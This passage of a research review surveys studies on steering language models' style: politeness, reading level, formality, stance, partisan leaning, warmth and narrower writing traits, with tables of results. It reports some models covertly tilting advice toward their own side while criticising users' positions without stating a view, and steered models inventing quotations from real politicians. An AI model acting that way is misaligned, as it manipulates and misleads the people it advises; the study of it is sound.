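A single politeness score also doesn't show what kind of politeness a model produces. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on phrases that avoid imposing on the reader, even when people prefer to build rapport. For example, a model might write "I'm sorry to bother you, but could you possibly send me your comments?" where a person would write "We'd love to hear what you think!" Human raters still preferred the models' responses overall. But if steering only adds more apologies and hedges, the text may become more polite without suiting the situation.

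### Reading level

Many tests of reading level use formulas that convert the length of words and sentences into a school grade. One of the best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here it is for three versions of the complete message about Mill Street:

| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
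| Simple: "The town wants to stop cars on Mill Street each Sunday. Tell me what you think by Friday." | 9.0 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| Plain: "The council plans to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Send me your comments by Friday." | 8.5 | 1.24 | 2.3 |
| Formal: "The council intends to prohibit motor traffic on Mill Street on Sundays. The deadline for the submission of comments is Friday." | 10.5 | 1.57 | 7.0 |

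With a reading-level formula, a user can request an exact grade and check the result, which isn't possible for politeness. But a short text full of difficult ideas can get a low grade, and a model can lower the grade by leaving out content.

Models asked for a particular reading level tend to move toward it but miss it. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) asked several models for text at each grade from 1 to 12 and averaged their errors across four readability formulas. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 missed by more as the requested grade rose. Standard Llama 3 hardly responded to the requested grade, but a version trained for the task followed it closely.

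*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern in earlier research, where models follow the general trend but often miss the requested level or change the meaning. The paper therefore combines several measures of difficulty with a check on content, so that a system can't succeed just by deleting the hard parts.

SWAI's best results are on reading level. An and colleagues used OneStopEnglish, a collection of news articles in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions for people learning English. The larger Llama produced the requested level 84.5% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge, the figure was 85.2%.

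Length is unlikely to be the main explanation for the judges' ratings, although the maximum output length also differed between levels, from 650 tokens for elementary texts to 1,000 for advanced ones. In a control experiment, An and colleagues asked for elementary text but used the word scores for advanced text. With all other settings the same, accuracy for the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

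Human readers could also recognise the levels, though less reliably than the judges:

| Requested level | Llama with SWAI | Diffusion models with DLM-SWAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 78% | 92% |
| Intermediate | 63% | 57% |
| Advanced | 73% | 60% |

Each test had only three annotators, and the percentages in the Llama test are consistent with a sample of 17 texts per level. In the diffusion test, the annotators saw texts in sets of three and knew that each set contained one text per level, so they only had to put the texts in order, which is easier than judging one on its own. Even so, they often confused intermediate and advanced texts.

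Free continuation was slightly harder than rewriting. When the larger Llama continued an article from its first one or two sentences, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 78.1%. In the earlier experiments on verb tense, by contrast, repeating or converting a given sentence was much harder than writing freely. The results may differ because the reading-level "rewrites" weren't very faithful.

In SWAI's examples on the topic "Amazon", the elementary text is about the loss of the rainforest, part of which it wrongly places in Africa. The intermediate text is about the company's name, and the advanced text is about environmentalists and capitalists. An and colleagues measured reading level and perplexity in this test, but not whether the content stayed the same.

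An and Han compared their outputs with the source texts using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The scores for reading level were 0.24 for Dream and 0.19 for LLaDA, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 for politeness. Simplifying a text naturally lowers the score, but some of their examples lose the message completely. For example, a question about whether the Amazon forest, river or retailer matters most became a statement that people "think about different things".

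Activation steering can also change reading level. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) used steering vectors to make summaries easier or harder to read. Text quality held up at strengths below 1 in either direction and dropped sharply above 2. Automatic readability scores agreed with those of an LLM judge, so the vectors changed difficulty and not just length.

### Why is one direction easier?

Lai and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because models learn mostly from polite, neutral and formal text, and because they tend to give safe responses.

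The first explanation predicts that models write fairly formally by default, and there is some evidence that they do. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) measured the style of four diffusion models before steering them. Two small models with 124 million parameters scored 55% to 58% for formality. LLaDA and Dream, which are about 60 times larger, scored only 22% to 27% for informality. Zhou and colleagues steered the small models towards formality and the large ones towards informality because those directions left more room for change. The models differ in training, size and prompts, so the numbers don't show what made the large ones more formal.

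When a model writes formally by default, one common measure of success, the number of formal outputs, includes those that would have been formal without steering. Another common measure is how far the style moves, and a formal default leaves less room for improvement there. This may be why Llama 3's rewrites show such a large gap while the Causal-Steer experiments don't.

But the mix of training text can't explain all of Lai and colleagues' results. They describe the training text as mostly positive, yet Llama 3 turned positive reviews negative 76.4% of the time and negative reviews positive only 52.8% of the time. If models simply tended to produce the kind of text they had seen most often, Llama 3 should have been better at turning negative reviews positive than the reverse.

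The second explanation, training against rude or harmful output, fits politeness better than formality, because developers have good reason to train a model not to insult people but little reason to stop it from saying "gonna". Yet the formality gap in Lai and colleagues' results is slightly larger than the politeness gap.

Toxicity provides a more direct test. When asked to using DLM-SWAI, tuned diffusion models produced non-toxic text 92.5% of the time and toxic text only 15.4% of the time. An and Han see this as a sign of safety training. But untuned Llama produced toxic text just 0.5% of the time when An and colleagues prompted it to. So a model may fail to be rude because it has trouble following the instruction, even if it was never trained against rudeness.

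The results for GPT-2, which had no safety training, are also inconclusive. NeuroSteer moved the model more easily towards impoliteness, as the explanation predicts, but ordinary training on politeness data moved it more easily towards politeness. None of these politeness experiments compared a model before and after safety training with the same prompts and judge, which would be a better test.

#### Could the classifier be wrong?

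Classifier bias is a serious possibility in Lai and colleagues' results. The classifier labelled 80% of Llama 3's outputs formal when they asked for formal text, and 89% formal when they asked for informal text. This could happen if the model ignored the request or if the classifier calls almost everything formal. The results for politeness are similar, at 80% and 85%. However, 34% of the polite sentences came back unchanged, so at least part of the problem lies with the model.

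An and Han tested their judge, GPT-5-mini, on 200 human-written requests that people had already labelled. It correctly labelled 86% of the neutral requests, but only 59% of the polite ones and 51% of the impolite ones. Because it often misses impoliteness, steering towards impoliteness looks less successful than it is. But it misses politeness nearly as often, so this bias can explain only a small part of any gap in measured success between the two directions.

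#### Words that give a style away

An and Han suggest another reason: some styles have more distinctive words. They counted the tokens that scored above 5, which are much more typical of one level than of the others.

| Level | Tokens scoring above 5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 23 | 13.7 |
| Intermediate | 0 | 3.1 |
| Advanced | 6 | 7.0 |
| Polite | 14 | 11.9 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6.1 |
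| Impolite | 9 | 10.1 |

This explains well why the middle levels are difficult. "People" is a strong sign of elementary text, and "being" of advanced text, but hardly any word is typical of intermediate text. The explanation works less well for impoliteness, which has nearly as many strong signs as politeness, and more (193 against 158) when the threshold is lowered to 2. The explanation also mainly concerns methods that change the scores of individual words, and doesn't explain why Llama 3 ignores a written request.

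### Other languages

A model may be able to represent informal language even if it rarely produces it. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) looked for such a representation in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. The paper uses more than 8,600 examples of words that have both a literal and a slang meaning in English, Hebrew or Russian. "Fire", for example, can mean a blaze or describe an excellent film. The same words appear in both the literal and the slang examples, so the model has to use context to identify slang.

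The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 features most closely associated with slang in each language, using the same kind of frequency comparison as NeuroSteer. In layer 20, ten features appeared in all three lists, while most of the others appeared in only one. This overlap is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists never shared more than seven features and shared fewer than one on average.

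Steering with the shared features changed the formality of the output in all three languages, and in six others that the researchers hadn't used to find the features, including Japanese, Thai, Amharic and Georgian. The model evidently has some general representation of informality, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason chat models write formally. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) also steers formality in several languages, together with properties such as non-toxicity.

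Changing the general register isn't the same as choosing the right grammatical form. In Korean, the ending of a sentence shows the relationship between the speaker and the listener. *LoCar* (2026), a test for voice assistants in cars, uses three of the language's six traditional speech levels:

| Speech level | Typical use | Example endings |
|---|---|---|
| Hapsyo, formal and polite | Strangers, or to show great respect | -da, -kka |
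| Haeyo, informal but polite | Equals and everyday conversation | -haeyo, -ayo |
| Hae, casual | Close friends and family | -hae, -a |

Korean's middle speech level is both informal and polite, so steering towards informality could go too far and make an assistant speak to a stranger as if to a close friend. Some of these mistakes are also easier to detect in Korean than in English, because a tester can often identify the speech level from the verb ending without a politeness classifier.

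## Can a model's stance be steered?

In steering research, "stance" can mean a text's position for or against a proposal, its political leaning, or its warmth towards the reader. These can vary separately. For example, a conservative or a liberal can support or oppose a street closure, in a friendly or a cold tone. Experimenters have shifted all three by changing activations, but few checked whether they had changed the position itself or only the mood and vocabulary that usually go with it.

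### For or against a proposal

Chen and colleagues tested NeuroSteer on stance as they had on politeness, using openings that supported or opposed something and Qwen as the judge.

| Method | Disagreeing continuations of agreeing openings | Agreeing continuations of disagreeing openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 23% | 39% | – |
| Training all weights | 44% | 76% | 3.8 |
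| LoRA | 26% | 53% | 5.6 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.1 | 36% | 66% | 10.3 |
| NeuroSteer, strength 0.3 | 66% | 69% | 13.0 |

NeuroSteer was the best method for making the model disagree, but full training was better at making it agree. Tripling the steering strength added 30 percentage points in one direction and only 3 in the other. Even without steering, the model often switched sides, whereas it switched only about 5% of the time in the politeness test. Either these openings did little to commit the model to a side, or the judge made many mistakes.

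All ten percentages are whole numbers, which suggests that each test used about 100 openings. If so, chance could explain the gap between 69% and 76%, but not the one between 66% and 44%.

The sentences come from StanceSentences, a collection of statements by professional politicians, labelled as support or opposition in *Explainable Subjective Stance Classification with SetFit in Political Discourse* (Reyes, 2026). Chen and colleagues drew on the same 972 sentences to find the stance features and to test them. They report a split for politeness but not for stance, so the two sets may have overlapped partly or completely. The dataset's Hugging Face listing, *StanceSentences*, gives a size of 1,000 to 10,000 entries, so more sentences may have been available for a separate test.

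Overlap would probably help NeuroSteer less than it would help a method that can memorise whole sentences, because NeuroSteer keeps only a limited number of features. But those features could still reflect these particular politicians' favourite topics and phrases. A test on sentences from another source would show whether they do.

A further difficulty is that the labels record whether a sentence supports or opposes something, but that thing changes from sentence to sentence. A politician who welcomes a tax cut and one who welcomes a tax rise both count as supportive. Supportive sentences therefore have little in common besides the language of approval. Reyes trained a classifier on such sentences and found that words expressing support or opposition, and emotional words, were especially important to its decisions.

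Some of NeuroSteer's outputs fit this reading. In the example about financial aid, steering towards support made the model endorse the lack of aid. When Chen and colleagues steered towards opposition on an opening about the passage of the AI Act, the model wrote that the act would make it easier for companies to develop and sell AI products, which isn't really an objection. The experiment shows that NeuroSteer can make GPT-2 approve or disapprove more often, but not that it can make the model take a chosen side on a chosen question.

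### Advice that leans towards the model's own side

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of shifting targets by writing two opposite answers to each of 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made six models choose between the answers and treated each model's usual choice as its side, though this choice isn't evidence that the model believes anything.

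In fresh conversations, they then asked each model to argue for a given answer, or told it that the user leaned towards one answer and asked for help in thinking the question through. Two LLM judges scored every reply from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the model's own side. Each question yields a score s₁ for the request that matches the model's side and a score s₂ for the request that opposes it:

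influence of the model's side = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the request = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always backs the user fully scores +4 and −4, so its own side has an influence of 0 and the request has an influence of 4. A model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer scores +4 twice, so its own side has an influence of 4 and the request has an influence of 0. Scores of +3 and −1 give an influence of 1 for the model's side and 2 for the request.

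When asked to argue for a given answer, all six models did so almost perfectly, with an average influence of 3.87 for the request and nearly zero for their own side. They differed much more when a user asked for help with a question of public policy:

| Model | Influence of its own side | Influence of the user's lean | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
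| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Policy advice from every model except Grok favored one side only slightly. Grok began all six of its replies about cancelling student debt with "No", whichever side the user favored. Replies from all six models favored the model's own side more strongly on moral questions than on policy questions.

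The tilt can be hard for a user to notice. Across all subjects, models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies when that position conflicted with their own side, and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't state any view as its own.

Pradhan and colleagues then tried to reverse the tilt in the three models with downloadable weights. They computed a difference-of-means vector between requests that matched the model's side and requests that opposed it, and used it at two layers to steer each model away from its side. At full strength, three times the natural gap between the two kinds of request, Qwen's average score fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral also changed sides, but Muse barely changed. Half strength gave intermediate results.

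Pushing equally hard in a random direction changed little, so the reversal wasn't just the effect of a large disturbance. Removing the direction from the activations didn't change the advice either, perhaps because the model also stores the information elsewhere.

At full steering strength, about half of Ministral's replies were garbled, and the team excluded them. At half strength, 96% of its replies were usable and still moved in the intended direction, so the half-strength results are the better evidence for Ministral.

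At a score of −1.76, Qwen had gone past neutral and was arguing against its own side. The team got closer to removing the tilt by steering only when the user disagreed with the model. On moral questions, the replies then followed the user's leaning more closely. That may not be an improvement, since a model that supports whatever the user already thinks also gives poor advice.

The same push had little effect when the models had to argue against their own side. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that models use the information about their own side in advice but not in advocacy. The result is weak evidence for this, because the push was toward the side the models had been asked to defend and the scores were already close to the maximum. Pushing a model against the side it has been asked to defend would be more informative.

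### Partisan orientation

A partisan orientation combines positions on many issues with favourite topics and ways of talking. Lai and colleagues found an overlap of nearly 95% between the neurons for Democratic and Republican text, and their use of sNeuron-TST barely improved Llama 3's rewriting of political comments. The share of Democratic comments that a classifier accepted as Republican after rewriting rose from 35.5% to 37.8%, and the share of Republican comments accepted as Democratic rose from 48.2% to 50.3%.

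A model can represent the two parties differently despite this overlap. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1 for Democratic text, and 1 and 3 for Republican text. Both neurons are active for both parties, so the overlap is 100%, but subtracting the second value from the first gives 2 for Democratic text and −2 for Republican text. A steering vector can use this difference, unlike a method that only switches neurons on or off.

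*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations at layer 18, scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that the activations contain more partisan information than the model's answers show.

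The probe's direction reflects both political position and the different subjects the parties tweet about. When Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, one strongly Democratic feature responded to talk of voting rights, and one strongly Republican feature responded to complaints about the tax authority, immigration and censorship.

Tam steered along this direction on 150 prompts, with pushes of 15% to 30% of the size of the activations. Four of the published examples show how varied the results were:

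| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | Fairer and more effective healthcare | "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| "Repealing Obamacare would" | A "reckless" move, in a quotation attributed to Harry Reid | Higher costs for patients, with three health organisations opposed |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A "grave threat" to democracy, attributed to Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, followed by an argument that enlarging the court is legal |
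| Best places in the US to move to | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa |

Only the Medicare example clearly changes sides. Both texts about Obamacare oppose repeal but differ in whom they cite, which Tam calls a shift of register. In the Supreme Court example, the push to the left had the wrong effect, producing an attack on enlarging the court, which mainly Democrats had proposed. The answer about where to live also changed, though the question contains no proposal. Answers about which car to buy and how to power a home did not change.

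Tam describes the effects as systematic and predictable but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts had answers that switched sides, or what steering equally hard in a random direction would have done. The examples show that steering can reverse a model's stance, but not how often it does.

Some of the texts also contain invented evidence. When pushed to the right on Medicare, for instance, the model produced a quotation in which a real congressman predicts a tax increase of 20% to 30%. Tam could not find a source for such statements. But an invented byline also appeared when Tam removed the partisan direction instead of strengthening it, so the partisan push may not be the only cause.

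#### More than one left and right

A single axis also mixes views that don't always go together. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated four axes in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*: equality or free markets in economics, global or national priorities in foreign affairs, liberty or authority in civil life, and progress or tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then used the statements to build vectors in eight models.

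At layer 8 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the vector for economic equality, which the team counts as left-wing, pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for civil authority, which it counts as right-wing. Their similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. At layer 28 it was −0.17. Steering a model to favour redistribution at an early layer might therefore also make it favour strong state authority.

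Hu and colleagues measured how well the vectors identify political statements, but they gave only examples of steering full answers. When asked about inherited wealth, Mistral-7B summarised both sides without steering and challenged the legitimacy of inheritance when steered to the left. Steered to the right at a strength of 2, it began "That's absolutely right!" and called inheritance a fantastic way to pass on wealth. This changed the tone from detached to enthusiastic as well as changing the position. At 2.5, the answer broke down into words such as "believe", "support" and "agree", and didn't mention markets. The vector evidently contained a general tendency to agree as well as an economic view.

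Steering didn't always work on answers about healthcare, possibly because most of the headlines were American. Steering Mistral to the right on a statement about taxing the rich moved the middle layers towards a negative answer, but it moved the last two towards calling the question subjective. A model trained to stay neutral may therefore avoid the question instead of changing its stance.

#### Other languages

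In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The test scores agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions on an economic and a social axis. Larger models generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English.

The team steered only one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. They used vectors built from English texts and changed a quarter of the model's attention heads. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the question. Answers in the other languages also moved that way, but sometimes many of them became unusable. The table shows the average number of unusable answers, out of 62, at a steering strength of 25.

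| Language | Unsteered | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers left fewer than half of the propositions with a usable answer, so the model's new position on the compass isn't very informative. At a strength of 30, steering in either direction left about 35 unusable answers in Romanian. Weak knowledge of a language doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Llama 3.1 officially supports French but not Slovenian, yet many more answers stayed usable in Slovenian than in French.

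Gurgurov and colleagues also point out that forced choices may not capture a model's natural behaviour. A model that chooses "agree" more often may still write a balanced essay on the same subject.

### Warmth and distance

Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wanted a chat character who is sometimes keen and sometimes guarded. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, they tried to control this with one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers with 9,216 of these neurons each.

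To find it, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, when a friend has made a playlist, the guarded character might listen later, while the eager one is already listening. They compared the activations and found neuron 7515 in layer 9. Raising its value made the character more distant.

Three language models rated each reply's distance on a scale of 1 to 5, without being told which replies came from the steered model. Each condition had only 27 replies, three to each of nine messages. For comparison, Chawla and Dhiman pushed three randomly chosen neurons in the same layer.

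| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons, strength 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, strength 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, strength 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The chosen neuron, 7515, clearly had the largest effect. But the random neurons also made the character more distant, and the most effective one produced 38% to 48% of the increase that neuron 7515 did at the same strength. Any disturbance of this size may therefore produce part of the effect. The comparison also used only three random neurons, from a layer of more than 9,000.

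The steering direction could also change during a conversation. In dialogues with 24 planned switches between warm and cool, the raters saw a change in the right direction 18 to 21 times, compared with 7 to 9 times for a random neuron. But on the warm turns, the character was about as warm as the unsteered model, which was already friendly. These dialogues show that the neuron can add distance and remove it, but they give little evidence that it can add warmth.

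The human evidence is limited. One reviewer compared pairs of replies and judged many pairs to be about the same. When the reviewer noticed a difference, the steered reply was usually the more distant one.

The character was sometimes so distant that it didn't answer the question. When asked what 9 times 6 is, the unsteered character was right in all three trials, and the character with a random neuron raised was right in eight of nine. With neuron 7515 at 0.3, the character gave the answer in one of three trials, and at 0.4 in two of three. One of its evasions was "Who cares about math". Every number it gave was correct. Three trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a user who wanted a cooler tone would probably still want the answer.

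Without the character prompt, the neuron had much less effect. On six ordinary assistant tasks at a strength of 0.3, the warmth rating fell from 3.28 to 3.06 and the task-completion rating fell from 4.06 to 3.97.

### Is stance a style?

Linguists have good reasons to treat stance as part of how people write. Reyes draws on *Styles of Stance in English*, a 1989 study by Douglas Biber and Edward Finegan, which lists the words and constructions that express stance. These include emotional words, signs of certainty or doubt, hedges, words that add emphasis, and verbs such as "must" and "may". A writer can change any of these without changing the proposal. "The closure will certainly help" and "The closure might help" both support the closure, but the first is more certain. Tam's texts about Obamacare similarly share a position but appeal to different readers.

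The objection is that these markers are only part of stance. Suppose a council clerk counts the letters for and against closing Mill Street. Making a letter more formal, more polite or easier to read doesn't change the count, but steering it from support to opposition does. The letter's writer would probably accept the first kind of change as editing and object to the second as misrepresentation.

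If only the topic and the facts about the street counted as content, turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one would be a change of style, and "style" would cover almost everything except the topic. The same vectors and features steer both stance and politeness, but that doesn't show that stance is a style, because they also steer refusal and truthfulness, which few people would call styles.

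Stance seems best divided into style, meaning how strongly a text takes a side and in what words, and content, meaning which side it takes. Partisan orientation includes both, which is why the same steering intervention can reverse a text's position on Medicare but change only the authorities it cites on Obamacare.

Warmth is closer to style, but it also involves some content. In one of Chawla and Dhiman's pairs, a friend asks to meet again soon. The eager character suggests tomorrow and the guarded one says maybe next week, so the replies differ in the plans they make as well as in tone.

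### How to tell a changed stance from a changed mood

A useful test includes texts in which stance and mood come apart:

| | Cheerful | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| For the closure | "Car-free Sundays on Mill Street will be lovely!" | "I'm sick of the fumes. Close the street on Sundays." |
| Against the closure | "I love my Sunday drive down Mill Street, so let's keep it open!" | "Closing Mill Street on Sundays is idiotic." |

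Steering that turns an angry opponent into an angry supporter has changed the stance without changing the mood. If the result is a cheerful supporter instead, it is unclear which change the vector caused. An experimenter can also separate stance from mood when building the vector, by using equal numbers of texts from angry opponents, cheerful opponents, angry supporters and cheerful supporters. Mood then cancels out when the average for opponents is subtracted from the average for supporters. Vocabulary, formality and length need to be balanced in the same way.

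Chawla and Dhiman first tried a comparison without such matching, between guarded replies and replies in the style of an ordinary assistant. The neurons they found either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. They found neuron 7515 only when both sets of replies were in the character's own voice.

The judge also has to separate stance from mood. Pradhan and colleagues gave their two judges both answers to the question and told them to score only net support, ignoring style, confidence and emphasis. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.98, but the team didn't check them against human ratings. A separate measure would show whether mood had changed too. The experiment also needs an equally strong push in a random direction and a count of replies that are garbled or avoid the question, because without these checks a damaged model can look well steered.

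The target of the stance must also stay fixed, which is easiest to check by reversing the proposal. A model steered to support closing Mill Street should oppose a motion to keep it open to cars on Sundays. If it supports both, the vector has only made it more likely to agree with whatever is proposed.

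## Which narrower traits respond to steering, and do the effects carry over to other tasks?

Formality, politeness and stance are broad attributes, but people also ask for narrower ones, such as rhyme, rhetorical questions or a few words in capitals. In July 2026, Subbiah and colleagues at Columbia University compared 36 such traits in two models and found some much easier to steer than others. The team then checked whether the same steering vectors worked on emails and summaries.

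### How the Columbia study worked

The traits come from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). PLUME has nine imaginary users, five who want summaries and four who want emails, each with their own preferences. One user wants forum posts summarised in the style of a tweet, with headers, rhetorical questions and words in capitals.

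Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose preferences that models don't follow by default, after finding that an older benchmark rewarded qualities such as "clear", which models show anyway. Their judge, GPT-4o, scores each preference from −2 (clearly contradicted by the text) to +2 (clearly shown). Qwen2.5-7B averaged about −1 when the prompt didn't mention the preferences, and 1.75 on summaries and 1.95 on emails when it did. The model can evidently write in nearly all of these styles, so if steering fails, a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

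Subbiah and colleagues steered the same Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a vector for each trait as follows:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and general questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?"
2. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, which gave 5,000 answers per trait.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored the trait in each answer from 0 to 100. The team kept answers above 50 as positive examples and answers below 50 as negative ones, if they matched their instructions.
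4. From these examples, the team calculated a difference-of-means vector, averaging over all the tokens of each answer.

They then tuned the layer and steering strength for each trait by trying layers 16 and 20 with strengths from 1 to 5 on five questions. They chose the setting that brought out the trait most while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100, then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. Earlier researchers had generally accepted a coherence of 50.

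GPT-4.1-mini also scored coherence, so the same model filtered the examples, guided the tuning and judged the results. Earlier researchers had checked its trait scores against human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but not for writing styles. The scores therefore show each vector's best-case performance, because the team tested it with the same judge and the same kind of question they had used to tune it.

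### Which traits worked

Six traits ranked among the ten most effective in both models, and six others among the ten least effective.

| Top ten in both models | Bottom ten in both models |
|---|---|
| Formal tone | Rhyme |
| Informal tone | Screenplay style |
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person narration |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions ("if … then") |
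| Capitals for emphasis | Question-and-answer structure |

Two random lists of ten traits out of 36 would share about three, so the models agree more than chance would predict. But emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia (words like "buzz") only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often didn't show the trait.

### Are whole-text traits easier?

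Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble the way models usually write, and worst for unusual traits that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme at the end of a line.

The first half of this explanation fits the table poorly. Steering worked for emphatic capitals and rhetorical questions, which affect only a few words or sentences, but failed for screenplays and tweets, which have a distinctive form throughout. The second half fits better, since chatbots often write formal answers with bullet points and steps. But steering for "if" sentences failed, even though they are also common in ordinary advice.

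Familiar traits may also have scored higher partly because Llama shows them without steering. The paper doesn't report how strongly each trait appeared in unsteered answers. If Llama already answers a question about public speaking with a list of steps, a high score for step-by-step structure is weak evidence that the vector worked. PLUME's preferences are unusual for emails and summaries, but some may be normal in answers to general questions.

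Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, dealt with this problem by excluding every case in which the unsteered answer already had the trait. They tested 150 traits on 50 prompts in three small models. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels. The table shows the success rates for difference-of-means vectors.

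| Kind of trait | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | All capitals, emojis, exactly three bullet points | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Manner | Formal tone, jokes, rhetorical questions | 24% | 30% | 21% |
| Persona, topic or overall form | A teacher's voice, tweet style, mentions of music | 23% | 27% | 20% |

The rates are low partly because they cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong. They partly support Subbiah and colleagues, because surface features were clearly the hardest to steer. But traits that shape the whole answer had slightly lower rates than traits of manner.

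Several of the surface features require a model to count or to act at a particular point, such as writing exactly three bullet points or ending with a set phrase. A steering vector adds the same push at every token, so it cannot count or wait for the end of a line. This could explain why steering failed for rhyme, and for screenplays and question-and-answer texts, which have to switch between different kinds of line. Capitals for emphasis can appear almost anywhere, but so can "if" sentences, which failed, so this explanation is also incomplete.

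In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, also published as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) could steer Llama 3.1 8B towards double spacing but often not towards capital letters. This seems to contradict the Columbia result, perhaps because adding emphasis to a few words is easier than following a rule about capitals. Trait scores averaged 91 out of 100 for personality traits but only 51 for imitations of public figures. They argue that steering can change a model's general manner but can't supply the knowledge needed to write like Marie Curie.

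#### Could better tuning rescue the failures?

Steering may also fail for a trait because the experimenters chose the wrong layer. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched all the layers of three models for the best way to steer 20 traits, such as apathy and a habit of comparing everything to cooking. The best layer differed from trait to trait. For some traits, many combinations of layer and strength worked, while for others a small change ruined the result.

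Subbiah and colleagues tried steering at only two layers, and Bas and Novak at only one, so some of the traits they failed to steer might have responded at other layers. This is a serious reason to doubt any fixed list of "unsteerable" traits, but Robertson and colleagues found that some traits stayed difficult to steer even after a thorough search.

### From general questions to emails and summaries

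To test transfer, Subbiah and colleagues reused the vectors, layers and strengths they had tuned on general questions. The models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails from source texts, and GPT-4o scored them on PLUME's scale from −2 to +2.

Many traits weakened, especially in summaries, but tweet style became stronger in both models. Second-person narration and a structure with headers weakened greatly in both. The team suggests that summaries are an impersonal kind of text that models don't naturally give much style.

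The larger losses in summaries than in emails may come from the traits rather than the task, though, because PLUME assigns each trait to either an email user or a summary user. Formal and informal tone appear only in the email tasks, while rhyme and screenplay style appear only in the summary tasks.

The change of judge adds more uncertainty, because a score of 70 out of 100 from GPT-4.1-mini has no exact equivalent on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Some of the movement could also be chance. The team picked each setting because it scored well on five questions, so some vectors probably looked better than they were and would have dropped on any new test. Tweet style started near the bottom, so it had more room to rise. Even without steering, a summary of a forum post may also resemble a tweet more than an answer about public speaking does.

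*Beyond Multiple Choice* provides evidence that summaries aren't always hard to steer. The researchers built vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, then used them to steer 13 models as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They could control topic, sentiment and reading level for all three kinds of source text. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was strong enough to damage the writing, probably because of the models' safety training. But most of these attributes are broad, and the researchers tested many steering strengths on the summaries instead of using one tuned elsewhere.

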